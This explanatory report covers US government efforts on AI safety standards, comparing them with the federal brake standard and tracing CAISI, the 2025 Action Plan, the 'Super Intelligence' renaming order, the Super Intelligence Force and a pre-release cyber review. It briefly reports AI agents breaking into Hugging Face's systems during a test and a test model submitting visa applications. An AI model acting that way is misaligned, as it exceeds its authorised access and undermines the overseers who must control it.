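# Government safety standards for advanced AI and the US administration's approach to superintelligence

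## What safety standards are and which US bodies write them

A safety standard is a written requirement that a product has to meet before people treat it as safe enough for some use. Cars, elevators and household wiring have had such requirements for generations. Governments and companies are now trying to write them for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time.

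Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A model can be capable without being well aligned. For example, it may be very good at breaking into computers and also do it when nobody asked. This is most worrying for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, because people might be unable to correct such a system if it were badly aligned. Since 29 September 2026, an executive order has required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order leaves the legal meaning unchanged.

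Most federal arrangements for frontier models are voluntary, and few resemble what an engineer in an older industry would call a standard. Comparing them with a standard that works makes it easier to see what they lack.

### Standards, regulations and commitments

The federal government defines "standard" broadly. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, the Office of Management and Budget directive to agencies better known as Circular A-119, includes rules and guidelines for products, production methods and management systems, as well as definitions, test methods and labels. It excludes institutional codes of ethics. A safety standard is narrower, with a stated scope, a way of testing and a criterion for passing.

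A standard by itself is not legally binding, but a regulation is. An agency issues regulations under powers that Congress has granted, and a company that breaks one faces legal consequences. An agency can make a standard binding by writing it into a regulation or citing it there. The federal brake rules, for instance, cite a method for measuring the road's grip from ASTM, a private standards organisation, which makes that method part of the regulation.

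Circular A-119 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards that the government writes for itself, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. Private bodies develop these consensus standards through an open process with balanced membership and a right of appeal. An agency may write its own standard if no suitable consensus standard exists, which matters a good deal in a young field like AI. The circular also tells agencies to consider whether a standard sets performance criteria (the car must stop within a set distance) rather than design criteria (the car must have a brake pedal).

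A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no agency can force a company to make. A company that publicly breaks such a promise may still face a claim for deceptive practices, according to Arnold & Porter.

Whatever its legal status, a safety standard needs six parts to be effective. The scope defines which products it covers, the requirement defines what those products must do, and the test method defines how to measure whether they do it. The pass criterion is the number or finding that separates a pass from a fail. The standard also needs someone to check products against it and a consequence for those that fail. Circular A-119 calls this checking "conformity assessment", a term that covers a supplier's own declaration as well as outside inspection, so the checker need not be the government.

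### How a brake standard works

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 covers light vehicle brakes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces it. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*.

The standard applies to passenger cars built on or after 1 September 2000, and to other vehicles with a gross weight rating of 3,500 kilograms or less built on or after 1 September 2002. Anyone with a vehicle's paperwork can work out whether the standard covers it.

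The main requirement is that the vehicle stop within set distances in a 24-step sequence of road tests. The steps include stops from high speed, stops with the engine off and stops after part of the hydraulic system has failed.

In one step, which NHTSA calls "cold effectiveness", the driver brings the vehicle to 100 km/h and stops it in neutral in as short a distance as possible, six times. The testers do this with the vehicle fully loaded and again with it nearly empty. The air must be between 0 and 40 °C, the wind no stronger than 5 metres per second, and the road surface's friction coefficient 1.02. No wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second while the vehicle is moving faster than 15 km/h.

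The pass criterion is 70 metres, and one stop out of the six within that distance is enough. For vehicles too slow to reach 100 km/h there is a formula:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

S is the stopping distance in metres and V is the test speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the formula gives the same limit of 70 metres (10 + 60), and at 80 km/h it gives 46.4 metres.

In the US, vehicle manufacturers certify their own vehicles. US law has no type approval for vehicles, the system in which a government must approve a design before anyone may sell it. According to a notice on NHTSA's test procedures (NHTSA, 2020), manufacturers must use "reasonable care" in certifying a vehicle but need not run the official test. They can use simulations or engineering analysis instead, if these give good grounds for believing that the vehicle would pass. NHTSA then typically buys new, certified vehicles and tests them by the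 published method.

This arrangement could easily lead manufacturers to design only for the tests, so where the standard gives a range of conditions, the vehicle must comply at every point in the range, not only the one the testers pick. In its laboratory procedure for Standard 135, NHTSA warns manufacturers that a vehicle may fall short of the standard even if they have run every test described there.

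A manufacturer may not sell a vehicle that does not comply. If it has already sold some, it must report the noncompliance, notify the owners and provide a remedy. Penalties can reach $27,168 per violation, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). The manufacturer has 60 days from filing its report to notify owners. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026) shows that a final remedy was available within that time in nearly 80% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025.

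A recall from the summer of 2026 shows how the system works in practice. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V414* (2026), the carmaker FCA US said its own compliance staff had opened an investigation on 7 April into brake-control software in new Jeep Grand Wagoneers. On 25 June the company concluded that 11,980 vehicles did not comply with Standard 135 or with the standard for electronic stability control. It filed the report five days later and offered a software update. The company that had certified the cars thus also reported that they did not comply, and it could have faced penalties for failing to do so.

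The vehicle safety statute requires standards to be stated in objective terms. NHTSA cites a 1972 appeals court decision under which compliance must rest on "objective measurements and without recourse to any subjective determination", so two laboratories that test the same car should get the same result. Even a small deviation counts as a failure. Volvo found that certain trucks took 0.61 seconds to release their brakes, when a related brake standard allows at most 0.55. Volvo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V186* (2026) that no driver would notice the difference, but the trucks still failed, and nobody had to argue about whether they were "reasonably safe".

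That is a high bar for AI, as the rules for driverless cars have begun to show. Standard 135 assumes that a human driver brakes with a foot pedal. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle if the agency had no way to run its test on it. That was a problem for a car without a steering wheel, because one test uses a machine to turn the wheel. The agency withdrew that position in its 2020 notice. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the pedal requirement, a design criterion, for vehicles without manual controls and to keep the existing stopping distances, which are performance criteria.

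The performance criterion also has a limit. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, notes the agency's concession that the proposal does not address whether a driverless car brakes when traffic requires it. NHTSA can measure how fast the car can stop, but it has not yet proposed a standard for the software's decision to stop. A similar gap separates tests of an AI model's capability from tests of its behaviour, which is a large part of what people fear about frontier models.

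### The federal bodies

No federal agency has the power over AI models that NHTSA has over cars. Four bodies share the technical work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, is the government's measurement laboratory. It develops test methods and publishes voluntary guidelines for companies, but it does not regulate them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them and serves as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

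The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the military and the intelligence services and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, its director also decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models" for federal review.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It also helps operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure protect theirs.

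### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

The federal government began with voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven of them to the White House, namely Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight commitments they made. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about managing risks. They would guard unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop technical means, such as watermarks, for users to recognise AI-generated content, to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, to research societal risks such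 as bias, and to develop AI for problems like cancer and climate change.

Compared with the brake standard, the fact sheet contains requirements and almost nothing else. It lists "security testing" but gives no method and names no result that would stop a release. A company could test a model, find something alarming and release it anyway without breaking the testing commitment as worded. The fact sheet also designates no one to check compliance and sets no penalty. The White House presented it as a first step and announced in the same document that an executive order was coming, so it would be unfair to call it a failed standard.

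That order, Executive Order 14110, followed on 30 October 2023, and part of it was binding. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights and the results of safety tests. The order provisionally identified these models by the computing power used to train them. It therefore had a scope and a legal obligation, but it set no criterion for passing the tests and only required companies to report the results, good or bad.

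Days later the administration announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST to work out how such tests should be done. The institute had no power to compel anyone, but it drafted guidelines and, according to NIST, tested a model before release with its British counterpart.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which also ended the reporting duty. The institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be renamed CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). This is puzzling, because the institute's guidelines were optional.

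People disagreed at the time about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported more attention to AI's commercial potential and continued work on testing and guidance.

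The Commerce Department's list of tasks for CAISI partly supports both camps. CAISI still evaluates models and makes voluntary agreements with developers, so MacKenzie was right about its core work. But the evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and bias, which was in the 2023 commitments, is not on the list. CAISI is also to assess adversaries' AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, tasks that belong more to trade and foreign policy.

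Under the statement, CAISI is to work with the rest of NIST to help industry develop voluntary standards. The statement does not set a result that models must reach or give CAISI the power to hold back a model that performs badly.

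## What the US administration has said about superintelligence

Federal agencies now use the phrase "Super Intelligence" even in statements about ordinary subjects, such as a web portal for government services, so its frequency does not show how seriously the administration takes superintelligence in the research sense. Officials' stated concerns are a better guide. Since July 2025, they have repeatedly cited cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models that act outside their instructions, and losing the lead to China.

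### The AI Action Plan

The White House published a national AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced CAISI's new name. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of the plan is about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American technology abroad, and its passages on AI's dangers are short.

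The White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI was to test for these risks, as Lutnick had already announced, and to look for back doors in adversaries' AI systems that Americans might be using.

The plan separately addresses the risk that AI might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. That person would probably need to order genetic material from a company that synthesises it, so the White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen the sequences ordered and verify customers' identities. It wanted a way to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This requirement is firmer than anything in the plan about AI models themselves, and it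 applies to laboratories, not AI developers.

The plan is more tentative about models acting outside their instructions. The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The White House said the military cannot make full use of systems it cannot predict, so it treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake. People who fear superintelligence want much the same research because they doubt anyone could correct such a system once it misbehaved.

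The White House devoted far more space to China. It wrote that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and proposed several ways of holding rivals back. The Commerce Department would look into using location checks on advanced chips to detect any that had ended up in countries of concern. It would also write new export controls on the components of chip-making machines, because existing controls covered the complete machines but left out many of their parts.

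The White House connected China with its other worries in one sentence of the plan, reasoning that because America leads, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing American models would therefore help show what to defend against. This is a sensible argument for testing, and it also shows that the plan is about current models and the next few after them. None of its recommendations mentions superintelligence.

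### From the race to the attack vector

The administration's language about competition became stronger in December 2025. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

That same month, Congress addressed something closer to superintelligence in the research sense. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee on AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Trump signed the act, but the instruction came from Congress, so it is weak evidence of the administration's own concerns.

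By the summer of 2026, security had become a higher priority. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up federal review of covered frontier models. It also directed agencies to harden the government's own systems and work with companies on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an "emerging attack vector". Both categories treat AI as something people use, for the country or against it, and neither is a good fit for a system that pursues its own aims.

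The White House still presented its record mainly as one of deregulation. Its fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with eliminating the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies. It also lists a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using models with ideological biases.

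### Renaming AI

Trump began promoting the new name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, used the name in the Security Council the next day. Kratsios spoke about economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to a client alert by the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, on Mondaq.

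On the day Kratsios spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They used nearly the same word as Kratsios but meant something different by it, a single type of AI, and they wanted to leave the rest legal. In the trade press, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had already compared the president's label with the phrase's original meaning.

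Trump made the name official on 29 September with Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He signed it hours after nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders came to lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text, which requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, and statutes keep the old term because only Congress can amend them.

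Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old words "in any applicable setting". It is unclear how this would affect, for example, a company that bids for a contract to supply "AI software". Arnold & Porter advises companies to check their wording in proposals, filings and replies to agencies, but to keep the old terms when they cite existing laws and contracts.

The legal meaning stays the same for now because the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, to meet objectives that people have set. Email spam filters and software that picks the next song in a playlist fit this definition, so both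 now count as Super Intelligence in federal usage.

Trump said he made the change because the old name no longer fit the technology. According to the order, today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence, and they offer "limitless opportunities". The order mentions no dangers. In a White House fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes, the administration said the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology.

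Journalists mostly saw an attempt to improve AI's reputation. Hindustan Times cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Both explanations could be true, and only Trump knows how much each influenced him. But the official reason is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes spam filters, while the journalists' explanation fits Trump's own remark about how the word sounds. He told an audience on the morning of the signing, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial."

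The order gave Kratsios 60 days to send the president draft legislation defining Super Intelligence in federal law. His proposal had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, list the statutes that Congress would need to amend to match, and recommend any further action by the president. Wiley expects those statutes to include the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. The new definition could therefore change what NIST has a mandate to write standards for.

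The definition must also reflect "the capabilities described in section 1" of the order, which will be hard because section 1 is about amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. Nobody can measure either of those precisely, so a definition that stayed close to this language would leave companies unsure whether it covered them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. The fourth leader is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in January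 2025. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from NIST or CAISI, where the government's specialists in testing frontier models work.

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted a charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that this began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. If the count starts on the day of the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report, based on a White House account, that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

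The members did agree to commission the President's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability".

The Action Plan of July 2025 already covered cyberattacks and biology, but it treated control as a subject for a research programme. By October 2026, control was one of the report's three areas. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and six companies had promised, in the Accord of 29 September, controls to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

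These incidents involved models that companies had already built, and the Force responded by telling companies to report such problems promptly. Worries about present models and about superintelligence overlap most on control, because a company that cannot keep today's agents inside a test has little reason to expect to control far more capable ones. The science advisers could extend the question of control to superintelligence, but the three headings don't require them to.

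### The case against slowing down

The administration's main argument about the pace of AI is that restraint would be futile. In a television interview on 12 October, reported by MeriTalk, Kupor said "There is no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing the technology if the United States slowed down. He said the goal was to "continue to win, which we are winning", and to do so responsibly.

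This argument depends on two premises: that Chinese developers would keep going if American ones slowed down, and that falling behind would be worse for Americans than anything that might go wrong if their developers didn't slow down. Kupor defended only the first. The administration mostly takes the second for granted when it talks about a race.

This assumption is reasonable for cyberattacks and weapons, where the danger depends on who has the tool. If China's security services had a much better system for finding software flaws than the United States did, American networks would be less safe, and a pause that let this happen would be a mistake. The US lead also lets the government see coming threats early.

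The premise is much weaker for models that nobody can control. If a company built a superintelligence that it could not correct, the danger to Americans would be much the same whether the company was in California or in Hangzhou, and it might come sooner if the American company won. At best, the argument that "China would build it anyway" shows that either country could cause the disaster, so it offers little comfort to someone who thinks such a system is a real possibility.

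Kupor said that companies that believe they are releasing harmful products they cannot control should take their duties under existing law seriously, and he pointed to product liability. Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying may make it more careful. That can work for a model that damages a customer's network, but it works poorly for harm too large for the company to ever pay for, which is the kind that people who worry about superintelligence have in mind.

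Many of the critics also want something different from what Kupor rejected. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. That rivals would carry on is a good objection to stopping alone, but Amodei proposes including the rivals in the arrangement. The objection applies more directly to Sanders and Casar, since an American ban would not bind a Chinese company. They could still reply that a ban would at least remove one of the possible developers of superintelligence.

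Trump's diplomacy complicates the premise about rivals. On 25 September, after his summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Another exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Two days before the US announcement, Kratsios had argued at the UN against new international structures. Apparently the administration objects less to talking with its main rival than to a body in which many countries would have a say.

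The talks suggest that the US and Chinese governments see some AI accidents as a shared problem. They do not show that China would accept limits, and a dialogue and an incident channel are far short of an agreement to slow down. Governments that see a problem as shared sometimes accept restrictions together that neither would adopt alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Kupor assumes that China would not do this for AI, but whether it would is unknown, and the dialogue is one of the few ways to find out.

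The administration also uses export controls to try to slow rivals, at least partly. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, and the Action Plan presents keeping those chips from adversaries as a matter of national security. If the controls work, the United States has some influence over China's pace as well as its own, and a bigger lead would leave more room for caution at home. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bipartisan criticism of how the administration has policed chip sales to China, and a push to tighten the rules in the year-end defence bill.

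So Kupor's argument is good against a long halt that China does not join, but much weaker against a joint slowdown or a delay shorter than the lead he says the US has.

### The missing definition and the SEC

Kratsios's 60-day deadline passed on 28 November 2026. As of 4 December, it was unclear whether he had delivered the proposed definition. The order does not say whether the proposal will be made public, as Arnold & Porter had pointed out, so he may well have sent it to the president on time without anyone outside the White House knowing.

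That Saturday, Trump criticised the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream for saying "Artificial Intelligence". He added, referring to "Super Intelligence", that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the post in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a headline that extends the claim to the whole country. Trump had already written on 8 October, according to Arnold & Porter, that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

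The SEC regulates financial markets and what public companies tell their investors, so it has no power over how journalists or the general public speak. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC has authority to define terms and could tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. Its staff could also issue guidance, or question companies whose filings still used the old words. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, so on 4 December the president's statement was the only basis for the mandate.

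The rule would require a firm that sold an ordinary customer-service chatbot to tell its shareholders that it was in the business of super intelligence. Some shareholders would take that to mean much more than a chatbot, which makes the rule a strange one for a regulator whose job is to stop companies from misleading investors.

The unfinished definition also matters to the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on AI superintelligence among the ideas gaining support from both parties. If Congress wrote the executive branch's broad meaning into law, a bill to ban "superintelligence" would have to exempt ordinary tools such as spam filters.

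### The cryptography statements of December

The most specific warning so far came on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and bank transfers, private messages and military networks depend on it. The agencies did not name the affected systems, and judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

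On the same day, the NSA sounded much more alarmed, urging operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the agency calling the combined danger from the AI discoveries and quantum computing "a significant threat". The two messages are consistent because a secret that has to last 20 years can be at risk today even if nobody can yet break the encryption. The NSA said adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

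Shortly before the statements, Anthropic published some of the research in theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its researchers found the results using unreleased Claude models. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces the company's summary. The main result is a method that would solve some of the underlying mathematical problems on a quantum computer faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is far slower than existing methods. Anthropic tried to extend it into a practical attack and failed.

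The company still considers both standards among the strongest available, but the work lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice they rely on. This is slightly awkward for the government, which wants everyone to move to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and seven other technology companies nevertheless backed that advice in a joint statement.

The companies may have disclosed information that is not public, beyond what is in Anthropic's papers. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that "we can't give you all the details yet". Without those details, outsiders cannot check the agencies' reassurance.

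Even on the most generous reading, these are discoveries by present systems. A model that helps experts find new results in a difficult branch of mathematics is ahead of nearly everyone in that branch, but it is still far from exceeding people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Official statements use terms that obscure this difference. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies expect "SI capabilities" to come into widespread use, including by cybercriminals and US adversaries. In federal usage this means that criminals will soon have better AI, but a reader who knew only the research sense of the term would think the agencies were forecasting that criminals will have superintelligence.

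On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the Accord and mainly discussed deadlines for carrying it out. The White House said afterwards that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that there was no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography (CNA, 2026, summarising Reuters). Independent specialists broadly agreed. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but said businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

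## Government review of models before release

The administration often mentions cyberattacks in its warnings about AI, and they are the only danger that its main scheme for reviewing new models is designed to measure. President Trump created the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and people have argued ever since about how free companies are to decline to take part in the scheme.

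### The steps in the order

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model, for example if the model may turn out to be very good at hacking. The order does not require companies to ask.

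The agencies use a classified benchmark to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold.

Before deciding whether a model is over the threshold, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the head of CISA. NIST helps design the scheme, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about these decisions, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in which models the scheme covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order gives this authority to an official under the Secretary of War rather than to a civilian standards agency. The firm expects the process to run as a classified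 intelligence function.

A company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order, the period ends when those partners get the model, which may be before the public does, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The company can attach conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses the model).

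The government also helps the company choose the trusted partners. The reasoning is that a model that finds software flaws is as useful to the people who repair them as to attackers, so the repairers should have it first. Under the order, agencies should help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE.

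Like the brake standard, the scheme has a scope and a test method, but it keeps both secret and has no pass criterion. The order does not specify any result that would stop a release, or what happens if the government finds something alarming on day 29. As written, the review gives defenders a head start and officials a look at what is coming, but it does not certify that a model is safe.

### The clause against licensing

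Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This only prevents officials from finding a licensing power in section 3, and does not guarantee that companies will never need permission to release a model. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, so an agency with another legal means of blocking a model can still use it. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

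The administration took time to settle on a policy for reviewing models before release. In early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

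Accounts differ on how much the order changed before Trump signed it on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) calls the final order a "scaled-back version" of the May draft, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two as nearly identical. BGR expected some disagreement about the length of the 30-day window but thought a voluntary framework was a workable starting point.

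### The framework nobody has published

The order left the details to a "voluntary framework" that the agencies would design with AI developers. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

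The White House presented the final text to invited companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies are relying largely on memory.

Almost everything known about the contents therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The most detailed early account is Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026). The table separates official information from press reporting.

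| Point | Executive order (official) | August framework (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework, which does not restrict them after release |
| Reviewers | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from various parts of the administration, with no single office in charge |
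| Government access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Up to 30 days, preferably with a model close to its public release |
| Security | Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together | Names unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
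| Incidents | No reporting process | No process for companies to report incidents publicly |

Reports about the framework define a covered model more vaguely than the order does. A benchmark with a threshold at least gives a yes or no answer, even if outsiders never see the questions, while "state-of-the-art" could mean the best model in the world or any of the best twenty. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know what I mean". Perhaps the loose wording only helps companies decide when to come forward, and the benchmark then determines whether a model is covered. That would make the vagueness less serious, but it is unclear how the two fit together.

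The limit on employees' access is also ambiguous, because Axios did not specify whose employees it meant. Nolan thinks the developer's own staff would have limited use of the model while the government examined it. That would be a big step, because companies use their models internally before release, and earlier governance proposals mostly did not cover internal use. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model for part of the July attack on Hugging Face. But if the limit applies only to government employees, it is an ordinary security precaution.

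Asking for models that are close to release lets the government test roughly what the public will get. But the review then comes after the company has done most of its work and has probably been using the model for a while. A problem that needed retraining would be hard to fix in 30 days.

The review excludes open-weight models, including the ones that US officials worry about most, the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review probably couldn't have covered those anyway. The exclusion may spare American developers of open models some work, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will come to prefer closed models because they look "government-approved".

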